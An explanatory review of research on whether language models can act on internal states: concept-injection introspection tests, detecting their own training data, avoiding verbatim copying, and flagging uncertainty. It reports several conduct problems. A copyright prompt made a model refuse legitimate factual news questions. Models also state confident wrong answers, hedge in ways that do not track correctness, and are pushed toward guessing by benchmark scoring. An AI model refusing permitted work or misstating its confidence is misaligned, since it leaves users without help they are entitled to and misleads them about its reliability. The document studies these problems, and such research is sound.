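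When the only possible answers were "injected thought" and "nothing", Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma 3 27B detected some injections with few false alarms on ordinary controls, much like Claude. But they also classified gaslight prompts as injections. With "prompt manipulation" as a third possible answer, Llama performed near chance and mostly answered "injected thought", while Gemma mostly answered "nothing". Qwen2.5-72B rarely reported anything with either set of answers. None of the three reliably distinguished changed activations from changed prompts.

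The test is demanding. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that some prompts will probably produce much the same activations as an injection, in which case no model could tell the two apart. They also injected concepts into Llama-3.1-70B at layer 2 of 80, because detection worked best there. A concept injected that early passes through nearly all the layers that process ordinary text, so it may look more like part of the prompt than one injected two thirds of the way through.

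### What counts as introspection

Part of the dispute is about definitions. Lindsey requires a self-report to meet four criteria. It must be accurate, grounded (it would change if the state changed) and internal (the model doesn't infer the state from its own output). It must also come from a *metacognitive representation*, an internal record of the state as a state of the model. Suppose a researcher stimulates the pattern for "love" and the model writes "I am thinking about love". The sentence is true and the stimulation caused it, but the model may have begun a stock phrase and filled in the most likely word, which would not require such a record. Lindsey's experiments provide only indirect evidence that reports meet this last criterion.

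Singh and colleagues distinguish *privileged access* from *second-order monitoring*. A task tests privileged access if its answers depend on the model's hidden states in a way an observer cannot recover from the input. They write this as a requirement that the mutual information I(t; y) between text and label be low and the mutual information I(h(t); y) between hidden states and label be high. No label computed from an unaltered model can meet this requirement if it is taken literally, because with fixed weights the text determines the hidden states and hence the label. The requirement makes sense if it concerns what an observer without the model could work out. Concept injection meets it automatically, since the text is the same whether or not a concept is injected.

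Second-order monitoring is a computation about another of the system's own computations. Singh and colleagues argue that privileged access isn't enough to show this, because everything a language model does involves reading hidden states. For example, a model reads its representation of a film review to classify the review as positive, which isn't considered introspection. They note that in people, damage to certain brain regions can impair confidence judgments without impairing performance on the task. A similar separation inside a model would be evidence of monitoring, but behaviour alone would not. On their reading, even the circuit in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* could be a general anomaly detector.

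*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* replies that detecting an anomaly can be introspection, provided the report is grounded, internal and not a direct translation of the injected state into words. It also offers evidence against the simplest form of the objection. Models rarely picked out the right position when the researchers wrote the concept words into the text instead of injecting concept vectors, or when they injected random vectors of the same size. But the study did not ask models to tell a changed text from a changed activation, so the three-way result still stands.

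### Which states a model can report

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) gives a more precise picture of what a model can report. It mainly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5, with some experiments on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These models are newer than those in Lindsey's study, though not the strongest available at the end of 2026. For each word, Gurnee and colleagues estimated the pattern of activations that makes a model likely to write that word now or later, averaging over a thousand texts. They then split each concept's vector into a part made of these patterns and a remainder.

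The part made of word patterns accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but it controlled the reports. In one experiment, the model thought of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then named it. Swapping this part for another item's put the new item among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the rest of the vector was swapped instead. The researchers also repeated the injected-thought test and got a similar result, but they wrote the claim of detection for the model, so the test measured only whether it could name the concept.

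If most of a concept's representation cannot affect what a model reports, a probe that reads all of the activations will often detect more than the model can report. This may also help explain why models could not report the arbitrary directions in Singh and colleagues' shuffled control.

What a model can report about its internal states can depend on the question it is asked. Gurnee and colleagues gave models passages with lines of a regular width. When a model continued such a passage, it broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared among its reportable patterns, and swapping the patterns that represent numbers did not affect the line breaks. When they asked how many characters a line contained, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer. The model was already using the length to place line breaks, and the question put that length into a form the model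 could report.

### "Do not think about aquariums"

An instruction can also require a model to control an internal state. Lindsey asked models to write an unrelated sentence while thinking about aquariums, or while not thinking about them, and measured how closely their activations matched the aquarium pattern. The match was stronger when models were told to think about aquariums. In Opus 4.1, it stayed slightly above zero even when the model was told not to think about them, though it had faded by the final layer. Positive and negative incentives, such as a promised reward for thinking about the word, had much the same effect as the two instructions.

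Gurnee and colleagues added a condition with no instruction, in which the target concept almost never appeared among the reportable patterns. It appeared more often when the model was told to ignore it, though much less often than when the model was told to focus on it. "Don't think about X" made the concept appear more often than "ignore X" did. Gurnee and colleagues compare this with the "white bear" effect, in which people told not to think of a white bear think of one more often. A prompt that names the forbidden content can therefore activate it, even if the model never mentions it in its answer.

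### What an instruction needs

A model can follow an instruction with a hidden trigger without introspection in the strict sense. To obey "flag when unsure", it needs a signal that is stronger on answers likely to be wrong, and it needs to add a warning when that signal is strong. The hit rate and false-alarm rate don't depend on whether some part of the network represents the signal as the model's own uncertainty.

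The three-way test also matters in practice because some instructions require more than a general sense that something is odd. That sense would be enough for "warn me if anything seems wrong". But for a trigger that names one particular state, it would be another stand-in, and the model would also act on unusual prompts that have nothing to do with that state.

Even with Lindsey's best result, a model would be only modestly reliable at following an instruction triggered by an internal state. Suppose that the state is present in 20 of 1,000 answers and that the model detects it 20% of the time. With no false alarms, the model would flag 4 of the 20 cases. A false-alarm rate of 3%, which is still possible after 100 control trials with no false alarms, would add about 29 wrong flags.

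## Can a model obey "do not repeat your training data"?

An injected concept is present in a model's activations while the model answers, but whether a sentence was in the training data is a fact about the past. A model can act on that fact only if training on the sentence left a detectable trace. Researchers usually look for this trace in the *loss*, which is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens of a text. Each probability is the one the model assigned to that token given the tokens before it.

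Training lowers a model's loss on its training texts, so a sentence it has seen should have a lower loss than a similar sentence it has not. The loss is calculated from the probabilities that the model computes for every token it writes, so the information would be available when the model needs it to follow the instruction. But any competent model also has a low loss on text that is easy to predict, such as "thank you for your patience", so a useful trace of training would have to distinguish text the model has seen from text that is just predictable.

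### One sentence, two models

Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, tried to separate them with two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Pythia. The developers of both families have published their training data, and a public search index gives the exact number of times a sentence occurs in each collection, whereas most earlier studies had to guess which texts a model had seen. Nik Khah took 747 sentences from the middle of six novels. The counts for such sentences often differ between the two collections. One from *Moby Dick* occurs about a hundred times in the OLMo-2 data and about ten times in the Pythia data, while one from the Sherlock Holmes stories occurs 5 times in the OLMo-2 data and 14 times in the Pythia data.

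Nik Khah ran each sentence through one model from each family, of similar size, and subtracted one loss from the other. In simplified form, suppose that the loss depends on the sentence's difficulty D and on the number of copies n in the training data:

OLMo-2 loss = D − b × log n(OLMo-2)

Pythia loss = D − b × log n(Pythia)

Difference = −b × [log n(OLMo-2) − log n(Pythia)]

D covers the sentence's fluency, quality and length, which are the same for both models and so cancel in the difference. If exposure leaves a trace, b is positive, and the family trained on more copies should have the relatively lower loss.

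The cancellation isn't perfect. The two families split text into tokens differently, and one may predict a particular author better for reasons unrelated to copies. For instance, OLMo-2 might predict Melville better because its data contains more prose of that period. Nik Khah therefore compared each sentence only with others from the same novel.

Within novels, the rank correlation between the difference in loss and the difference in copies was −0.084 for models of about 7 billion parameters and −0.065 for models of about 13 billion, where −1 would be a perfect relation. Only the first result was statistically significant, though rounding in the larger models' arithmetic may have weakened the second. If both quantities are normally distributed, a correlation of −0.084 means that, of two sentences from the same novel, the one OLMo-2 saw relatively more often has the relatively lower loss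 about 53% of the time.

A simpler test on the smallest OLMo-2 model, with 1 billion parameters, gives an idea of when the trace becomes strong. Nik Khah compared sentences from the training data with sentences absent from it, most of them made by replacing one word of a real sentence with a near-synonym. The model's loss separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.60. It did no better on sentences with hundreds of copies in the data than on those with fewer than ten, but the AUROC was 0.83 on twelve famous lines with a median of 1,192 copies.

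Even the 0.60 probably reflects little memory. The original sentence had a lower loss than its edited version in over 90% of pairs, and by about the same margin whether it had appeared once or a hundred times. The author's word fits better than the substitute. The low loss on the famous lines does suggest exposure, but both collections contain all of them many times, so Nik Khah could not vary the exposure while keeping the sentence fixed. The low loss might come from the copies or from whatever else sets famous lines apart.

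One result suggests that larger models carry a stronger trace. On the famous lines, the advantage of the original wording over the edited version grew from 0.55 nats (natural-log units) per token in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.93 in the 13-billion-parameter model. The twelve lines were the same for every model, so their fame alone cannot explain the growth. Twelve lines are weak evidence, but the leading models of 2026 probably have far more than 13 billion parameters, so these tests may understate what they retain.

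### Inserting documents by coin flip

Inserting chosen texts into the training data avoids the problem of fame, but it requires an expensive training run. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a late, 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's training. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents, nearly all real texts, matched for source, length and difficulty, and inserted one randomly chosen document from each pair into the data. The officially released model was trained on otherwise identical data in the same order, so it served as a control that had not been trained on the inserted documents.

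A single insertion lowered the average loss on documents new to the model. But tests that used only the trained model's token probabilities had AUROCs within 0.07 of chance. Comparing the model with the twin raised the AUROC to 0.767. Even then, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the other documents caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones.

A model in use can compute how probable a passage is, but not how probable the passage would have been if one document had been missing from its training. When Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers into the training data, papers they had not inserted also became more probable, by 0.042 nats per token, apparently because the model had trained on others of the same kind. Actual insertion added only another 0.023 nats per token. A model that judged familiarity by these probabilities would therefore respond more to the type of text than to whether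 it had trained on that text.

Repetition strengthens the trace quickly. The effect on papers inserted up to 32 times grew almost in proportion to the number of insertions. At the same 1% false-positive rate, detection began to catch most of them somewhere between four and eight insertions. This is far fewer than the thousand copies in Nik Khah's results, but the two studies tested texts of very different lengths. A paper contains thousands of tokens over which a small effect can add up, whereas Nik Khah's sentences had 10 to 16 words.

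Banaei and colleagues also inserted their documents near the end of training, and the effect faded even within that stage. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the stage's 23,852 steps kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. Post-training weakened the effect much less, leaving 89% of the average.

### What probes find

A model's activations might hold a better record of what it has seen than its token probabilities, which are only a small part of its activity. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, trained probes to tell training texts from other texts. The best AUROC was 0.78 for Qwen2-7B. For Tulu3, an open model with published post-training data, it was 0.553 on one part of that data and 0.605 on another.

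The choice of texts may explain much of this gap. In the Qwen2 test, the texts from outside the training data were more recent, so a probe could score well by detecting recent subject matter. Dai and colleagues checked for this with a classifier that used only each text's words and surface statistics. The probe did substantially better, which rules out crude differences in vocabulary as the explanation. But activations also encode meaning that word counts miss, so the probe may still have relied on the date. The Tulu3 test is fairer because its comparison texts were held out from the post-training data rather than taken from a later period.

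The table shows the largest possible difference between how often a model acts on training texts and how often it acts on other texts, calculated from these results using the normal curves described earlier.

| Study | Test | AUROC | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nik Khah | Loss, ordinary sentences | 0.60 | 14 points |
| Nik Khah | Loss, famous lines | 0.83 | 50 points |
| Banaei and colleagues | Token probabilities alone, one insertion | At most 0.57 | 10 points |
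| Banaei and colleagues | Comparison with the twin, one insertion | 0.767 | 39 points |
| Dai and colleagues | Probe, texts that differ in date | 0.78 | 41 points |
| Dai and colleagues | Probe, held-out post-training data | 0.553 and 0.605 | 8 and 15 points |

Every value above 0.7 depends on fame, a twin or a difference in date. Without one of these, even a model that used the signal perfectly would treat training texts and other texts almost the same way.

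Dai and colleagues also distinguish between *decodable* and *used* information. Decodable information is how much better a linear probe predicts the next token from a layer's activations than a baseline that uses only token frequencies. Used information is the same improvement when the model's own output layer makes the prediction. This resembles the distinction between trace and readout, but both scores measure prediction of the next token, not of a label such as "this was in the training data". The researchers address membership only by training a model on some mathematics problems and comparing how the scores change on those problems and on others.

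Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict example texts, raised both scores more on the training problems than on the others. Reinforcement learning designed to bring out membership mainly affected used information, which fell for all problems but less for those the model had trained on. More used information about a training text means that the model predicts the text's next token better and is, if anything, more likely to repeat the text, but it does not necessarily mean that the model can tell where the text came from.

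The trace also depends on how a model learned from a text. Two rounds of fine-tuning on worked solutions raised the AUROC of a loss test on Qwen2-7B from 0.49 to 0.91. When Dai and colleagues instead trained the model on the same problems by rewarding correct final answers, without the worked solutions, the AUROC stayed at 0.49. Yet the model's accuracy advantage on those problems over similar new ones grew from 1 to 8 percentage points. Training on a problem can therefore change a model's behaviour without leaving a usable trace in the loss.

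### What counts as repeating

Even a model with a perfect list of its training texts would have trouble following the instruction, because "in the training data" has no single clear meaning. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete word for word. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages.

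Liu and colleagues checked a random sample of these cases and found near-duplicates in the remaining data for every one. A much stricter deletion, which removed any stretch of text sharing five consecutive tokens with a passage, reduced the share to about 1%. The remaining cases were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

The instruction doesn't specify how long or how similar a passage must be to count as copying. If only exact matches count, the new models didn't violate it, although most readers would call many of their completions copies. Counting any five-token overlap would rule out almost every paragraph of ordinary English.

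Chance makes the trigger even harder to detect in advance. Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that, for many works, a model may produce hundreds of outputs that are not verbatim copies for every one that reproduces 50 tokens. So whether an answer will contain a copy may not be settled when the model starts writing it. The evidence gets stronger as the model writes more of the passage, but by then it has already repeated part of it. A model that drafts its answer before showing it could change the passage if it recognized the problem.

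### How much models copy in ordinary use

A company that tells a model not to repeat its training data is usually worried about copying that nobody asked for. Aerni, Rando and colleagues measured this in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024). They gave chat models of that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1, everyday writing tasks such as a travel blog post or a tutorial, then searched a 10-terabyte collection of web text for matching passages. Depending on the model, 7 to 15% of the output was in strings of at least 50 characters that also appear in the collection. In people's answers to comparable tasks, the median was zero.

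Some of these strings are distinctive, such as part of a GPT-4o sentence about the frequency of microwaves that appears on only a handful of web pages. Others are stock phrases like "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Memorization explains some of the overlap, since news articles about real events overlapped almost twice as much when the events happened before a model's training ended as when they happened later. But the articles about later events also overlapped with the web, presumably because news writing is full of standard phrases.

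Aerni and colleagues didn't have the models' real training data, so they used the web as a substitute. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, instead chose three models whose training data is published (Comma, DFM Decoder and OLMo 3 32B) and searched all of it. They also counted only matches of at least 50 tokens, which rarely arise by chance.

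| What the model received | Outputs with a match of 50 tokens or more |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

OLMo 3 had the highest rate, and it often wrote coding exercises when given no prompt. Licences, templates and other standard texts made up much of the rest. These are base models, and Barmina and colleagues warn that post-training could raise or lower the rates. They did not test an instruction not to copy.

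Long copies are rare after ordinary sentences, which is good for users but means that even a fairly accurate model would often flag original text. Suppose 9 of every 1,000 outputs contain a long copy. A model that detected 90% of the copies and wrongly flagged only 1% of the other outputs would flag about 8 outputs with copies and 10 without. No result in the first table comes close to that accuracy.

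A model could still avoid some copying by relying on visible features of the text. For example, it can recognize a software licence without knowing whether that exact text was in its training data. This would prevent much of the copying that Barmina and colleagues found, but not all of it. When Comma received no prompt, 6.6% of its outputs contained a long passage that occurs only once in its training data.

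### What the instruction changes

Aerni and colleagues also tried to prevent copying with a system prompt. They asked for content "completely original and free from any existing text on the Internet", so that a web search for a few of its words would find nothing. The share of overlapping text fell from about 16% to about 6% for Llama 3.1, and by at least 3 percentage points for the GPT and Claude models. The models still occasionally reproduced strings of 600 to 700 characters.

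The instruction had an effect, but this doesn't show that the models detected their own copying. A model that avoids stock phrases everywhere will also overlap less with the web, which would be an average shift rather than selective obedience. A second prompt, a version of Anthropic's system prompt for Claude 3 Opus, gives this reading some support because it slightly reduced the overlap despite containing no general instruction to be original.

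The longest strings are more informative. If a model rewords a little of everything, long strings should disappear first, because changing one word every 200 characters breaks up a 600-character string but leaves most 50-character strings intact. The prompt against copying did shorten the longest strings, while the Claude prompt made no difference beyond about 100 characters. The shortening could come from general rewording or from some ability to detect long copies. But in the remaining cases, the model changed nothing for hundreds of characters, even though a long memorized passage should leave the strongest trace.

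An inability to detect copying may not be the only reason for these failures. In the main experiment, which did not use the prompt, six of the nine longest strings contained code, such as the settings for a web server. There is often only one standard way to write such a file, and changing it to make it original could stop it from working, so a model might have good reason to keep the copy even if it recognized it.

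Comparing hits and false alarms, as described earlier, could separate these explanations if the model's training data is searchable. Researchers would count how often the instruction makes the model avoid passages it normally copies (hits) and how often it makes the model change passages it normally writes itself (false alarms). They would also test an instruction that asks for unusual wording without mentioning training data. If that instruction reduced copying just as much and changed just as many original passages, there would be no reason to think the model had detected anything. Aerni and colleagues measured only the overlap that remained, which cannot settle the question.

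### Prompts about copyright

Some companies have used a narrower version of the instruction, limited to copyrighted text. In *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested six such system prompts, three of them from real products. The one for DBRX, an open model released in 2024, told the model that its training had not included copyrighted books, lyrics, poetry, news articles or video transcripts. A model has no way to check this. If it accepted the claim, it would conclude that it had no copyrighted training data to repeat, so the claim would give it no reason to hold back. But the prompt also told the model not to provide song lyrics, poems or news articles, and a model can see when a user asks for one of these.

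In their main test of memory, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B-chat on news articles until it could reproduce parts of them, then had it continue articles from their opening words. They scored each method by its *win rate*, the probability that its output resembles the original less than the output of another randomly chosen method does. The win rate was 19.6% without a system prompt and 54.1% with the best of the six prompts, which came from Microsoft's Bing Chat. Because a win rate only compares methods with each other, these figures do not show how much copying remained.

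The prompt worked by making the model refuse more often. In one example, the model replied that continuing the text would violate its policy on news articles. It could have recognized a news article from the opening words alone, so the refusal isn't evidence that it detected memorized text. The prompt also made the model worse at answering questions about facts in the news, even though copyright doesn't cover facts and the prompt hadn't forbidden them. The model's score on the articles the prompt was meant to protect fell from 40.5 to 33.4, and its score on other news articles fell by about the same amount.

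Wei and colleagues also ran a test with the whole article in the prompt, so that the model could see exactly what it should not copy. The same instruction raised the win rate of Llama2-7B-chat from 25.4% to 59.1%, a gain of similar size, although the two tests compared different sets of methods. Because the article was in the prompt, a hidden trigger cannot explain why the model, in one case, reproduced 154 consecutive words both with and without the instruction.

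On DBRX itself, the prompt with the false-sounding assurance had a win rate of 38.3%, against 28.2% with no prompt, while Bing Chat's prompt made almost no difference. Wei and colleagues seem to have supplied the articles in the prompt here too, so the result is weak evidence about memory. They tested the DBRX prompt only as a whole, so the visible rule about lyrics, poems and news could account for the entire improvement.

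A system prompt probably works better if it names visible cases, such as requests for lyrics or for a chapter of a novel, than if it refers to the training data. This leaves out passages that a model starts to reproduce while writing something else. *ParaPO* (2025) describes both prompts and output filters as temporary safeguards that do not remove the causes of copying, and uses further training instead. But a filter has a clear advantage over a prompt because it can compare the text with a list of protected works, which the model does not have.

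## Why does "flag when unsure" produce the wrong flags?

Models handle uncertainty badly as a trigger, even though it ought to be an easier one than membership. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in autumn. "If you know" is a hidden trigger, and the three different dates suggest that the model had not learned any particular one, yet it answered every time.

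Chatbots also give few warnings. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites a test from March 2025 in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from excerpts. It was wrong 67% of the time but hedged only 7.5% of its responses. Even if all the hedged responses had been wrong, they would have made up just 11% of the errors.

### Signs of uncertainty inside the model

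*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) gave early evidence that models have a usable signal. With the right prompt, a model could give a probability that its answer was correct. *AbstentionBench* notes that these probabilities were better calibrated in larger models.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the signal in the activations of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had a model answer each question 50 times and recorded how often it was right. They then trained a probe to estimate this success rate from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimates had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual success rates.

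Part of this signal may come from the questions. Some mathematics problems are harder than others, and a probe could succeed by recognizing hard types of problem rather than by detecting the model's own uncertainty.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that probes on the activations just after an answer could detect both whether the answer was correct and how much confidence the model would later state. These probes worked at earlier layers than probes at the point where the model states its confidence. The model apparently assesses the answer as it finishes writing it and retrieves the result when asked. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but often fail to decline the unsolvable ones.

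*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* goes beyond probes and applies a form of the grounding test. The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain, and added a vector for high or low confidence to its activations. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. So an internal state related to confidence affects whether the model answers.

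The same experiment also shows that this state is a weak guide to errors. Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% when it abstained most and 53.7% when it abstained least, a small gain given how many more questions it declined. A probe on its activations separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59. Under the normal curves from earlier, the flag rates for right and wrong answers would then differ by at most 13 percentage points.

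These results are consistent with Miao and Ungar's. Gemma had to recall obscure facts, such as who won a particular engineering award in 2010. Such questions may look equally hard whether or not the model has learned the answer. There is a trace of uncertainty in both cases, but it is much more useful for some kinds of question than for others.

### What a confidence rating reflects

Models often fail to use even a strong trace when they state their confidence. Miao and Ungar compared the direction in the activations that predicts a model's success rate with the direction that predicts its stated confidence. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04. With a prompt for only a confidence rating, the match was slightly better, with a similarity of up to 0.26 by a different measure. With a prompt for both a rating and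 a solution to the problem, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. "Flag when unsure" resembles the second prompt, since the model has to answer and assess itself in the same response.

Ratings could still be useful even if the two directions are perpendicular, because activations along them can rise and fall together. But other evidence also points to a readout failure. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) summarizes earlier tests of seven leading models, where every model's stated confidence failed a validity check.

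A rating may instead express how ready the model is to stand by its answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models for an answer and a confidence rating without mentioning any later decision. Each model then saw its answer again and had to commit to it or replace it with "I don't know". For the four models that did this without reasoning first (GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 235B), ratings in words predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC. The probabilities that these models assigned to their chosen answers did not consistently predict the decision better than correctness.

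Ratings seem to contain something that affects whether the model commits to an answer but has little to do with whether the answer is correct. A rating that was only a noisy estimate of correctness would also predict abstention well if the model abstained when the rating was low. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that the answer probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would abstain, but it was close to chance at separating right from wrong answers. Kumaran found the same mismatch between ratings and correctness in four reasoning models, including a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, though none of the models tested is among the strongest of late 2026.

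The consequences for flags can be estimated with the normal curves. The table covers the four models without reasoning on two sets of questions.

| Signal | AUROC for right and wrong answers | Largest difference in flags |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence rating in words | 0.53–0.65 | 4–21 points |
| Probability of the chosen answer | 0.62–0.80 | 17–45 points |

The models abstained on wrong answers 3 to 22 percentage points more often than on right ones. This difference is about what the ratings alone would allow, and much less than the answer probabilities could support. Poor readout is one reason for the shortfall. Another is that overall abstention rates ranged from 6% to 83%, and a model that almost never or almost always abstains cannot reach the largest possible difference.

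In an earlier test of GPT-4o, reported in *Causal Evidence*, the model answered 63.7% of questions correctly when it had to choose an answer. When it could abstain, it declined 56.6% of them, but its accuracy on the rest rose only to 69.1%. Assuming the option to abstain didn't change which answers it would have chosen, it withheld from users about 63% of its wrong answers but also 53% of its right ones.

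Making the instruction more exact does not fix this. The same researchers told models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a given percentage. GPT-4o abstained more as the percentage rose, but followed it only loosely. When its answer probabilities indicated 80% confidence, it abstained about half the time even at a threshold of 46%. Gemma 3 27B barely responded to the prompt written for GPT-4o, abstaining on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. It responded much more strongly to some paraphrases, but those may have changed only its criterion, not its sensitivity.

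### Hedging as a style

A model first learns phrases such as "I'm not sure" from human writing. Ulmer and colleagues explain that people hedge for reasons such as being polite, deferring to someone of higher rank or avoiding blame if they turn out to be wrong. A model trained to predict such writing learns when people use these phrases, and those occasions don't necessarily match the ones where the model itself is likely to be wrong.

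An experiment in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) isolates this effect. Chen, Lian and colleagues trained a 318-million-parameter model from scratch on only Classical Chinese, the literary language of China until the early 20th century. The model received no post-training, so nobody had taught it when to express doubt. They gave it 92 descriptions of real historical events and 92 of invented ones, and measured its *perplexity*, a score for how unexpected a text is to a model (the exponential of the average loss).

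Average perplexity was 31.3 for real events and 74.7 for invented ones. It was 132.8 for real events with a fictional addition, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination and then presenting the art of flying. If the scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen invented event would have a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen real one about 77% of the time.

Familiar combinations of words would be enough to lower the perplexity of descriptions of real events, even if the model had not learned which events happened. The complete descriptions appeared at most once in its training data, but parts of them were much more common. One phrase about a general marching from Longxi occurred 40 times, while the phrase for an invented campaign against the Arab Empire never did. Either way, the model had a signal that could have supported a warning.

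The model's language did not reflect that signal. Chen and colleagues counted expressions of doubt in 30 to 50 answers to each question and found an average rate of 8.3% for familiar questions and 3.5% for unfamiliar ones, the reverse of what a user would want. In the training texts, officials often begin with a formula such as "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed answer. The model had apparently learned the formula as part of a familiar kind of exchange. The reversal is only suggestive, because the averages come from seven non-independent stages of a single training run.

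Seven older English and Japanese models, none larger than 1.6 billion parameters, also failed to hedge significantly more on unfamiliar questions. The largest, GPT-2 XL, separated real from invented history best of the four English models, yet it completed a sentence about the population of Mars with "6.6 billion people". Chen and colleagues conclude that models need explicit training to express ignorance. The experiment supports this for small models, but much larger ones might still learn some of the connection between ignorance and hedging from text alone. The experiment also tested only spontaneous hedging, since the models had no instruction to flag anything.

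### Asking a model to hedge

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested whether instructions make models hedge in the right places. For each statement in an answer, they measured two quantities between 0 and 1. *Decisiveness* is how certain the wording sounds, according to ratings by Gemini 2.0 Flash. *Confidence* is how far 20 more answers from the same model support the statement. The score is

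faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model writes that a bishop died in 1342, and 8 of the 20 other answers agree, so its confidence is 0.4. If it states the date flatly, with a decisiveness of 1, it scores 0.4. If it writes "possibly in 1342" and that wording is rated at a decisiveness of 0.4, it scores 1. The overall score gives each level of confidence equal weight, so a model can't do well just because it is confident about most questions.

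The study covered 16 models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several sizes of Llama and Qwen. Without an instruction to express uncertainty, their average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and they often sounded fully certain even when their answers varied a lot. Adding an instruction raised scores by up to 0.2, and four wordings worked about equally well. With the best prompt for each of ten datasets, the averages ranged from 0.50 to 0.62.

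Liu and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score for random decisiveness, which is right for a model that picks at random between complete certainty and complete doubt. It is also the score of a model that always sounds completely certain. But some other ways of ignoring confidence do better. If every answer has the same decisiveness d, the expected score is

1 − [d² + (1 − d)²] ÷ 2

A model that always sounded 86% sure would therefore score 0.62, which equals the highest average any model reached with its best prompts. One that always sounded 50% sure would score 0.75. A model could make all of the observed gains by hedging every answer a little, without singling out the ones it was unsure about.

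Another result in the study supports this. Across datasets and prompts, 14 of the 16 models showed almost no relation between average decisiveness and average confidence, with correlations between −0.22 and 0.23. These averages could hide some tendency to hedge the less confident answers within a dataset. Liu and colleagues also tested longer prompts that tell a model to reflect on its confidence before expressing it. These improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the results to those of a simple request 83% of the time. A correlation between decisiveness and confidence across individual answers would show whether these prompts also made models better at choosing which answers to hedge.

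### Why models guess

Even a model that could read its uncertainty perfectly might not act on it, because most tests reward guessing. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess never scores lower than "I don't know", and it scores higher on average if it has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests of AI models and found that nine graded answers this way. Training a model to do well on such tests therefore teaches it to guess.

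A penalty for errors changes the best policy. If a wrong answer costs k points, the average score for answering is

p − k × (1 − p)

This is positive only if

p > k ÷ (1 + k)

For answering to be worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the penalty k must equal t ÷ (1 − t). A penalty of 1 point sets the threshold at 50%, 3 points set it at 75% and 9 points set it at 90%. Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3. They propose stating the threshold and penalty in the instructions of ordinary tests, so that the best policy for a model is clear.

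The argument applies most directly to abstaining, whereas "flag when unsure" calls for a warning alongside the answer. If a test scores only the answer, a warning doesn't change the score, so a model gains nothing by adding warnings to the answers that need one. If graders mark hedged answers down, as Kalai and colleagues say happens on many tests, the model scores better by leaving out warnings altogether. Rewarding accurate statements of confidence is one way to change this.

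Their theory also explains why models have so much to guess. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer ones it never saw. A statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data to estimate how many never appeared. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, provided it is well calibrated in a certain sense. This gives some support to the odd rule in the Opus 3 prompt about information found only once or twice on the internet. A model can partly follow that rule by judging how obscure a topic is, without detecting its own uncertainty.

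Such errors are not inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions and said "I don't know" to all others would never make anything up. Post-training could in principle make a model behave more like this, but the results so far are mixed.

*AbstentionBench* draws on 20 datasets for over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some lack necessary information, such as one that gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, without stating the dog's weight. Others have false premises or no known answer. The study tested 20 models from 2025 or earlier and found that larger Llama models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

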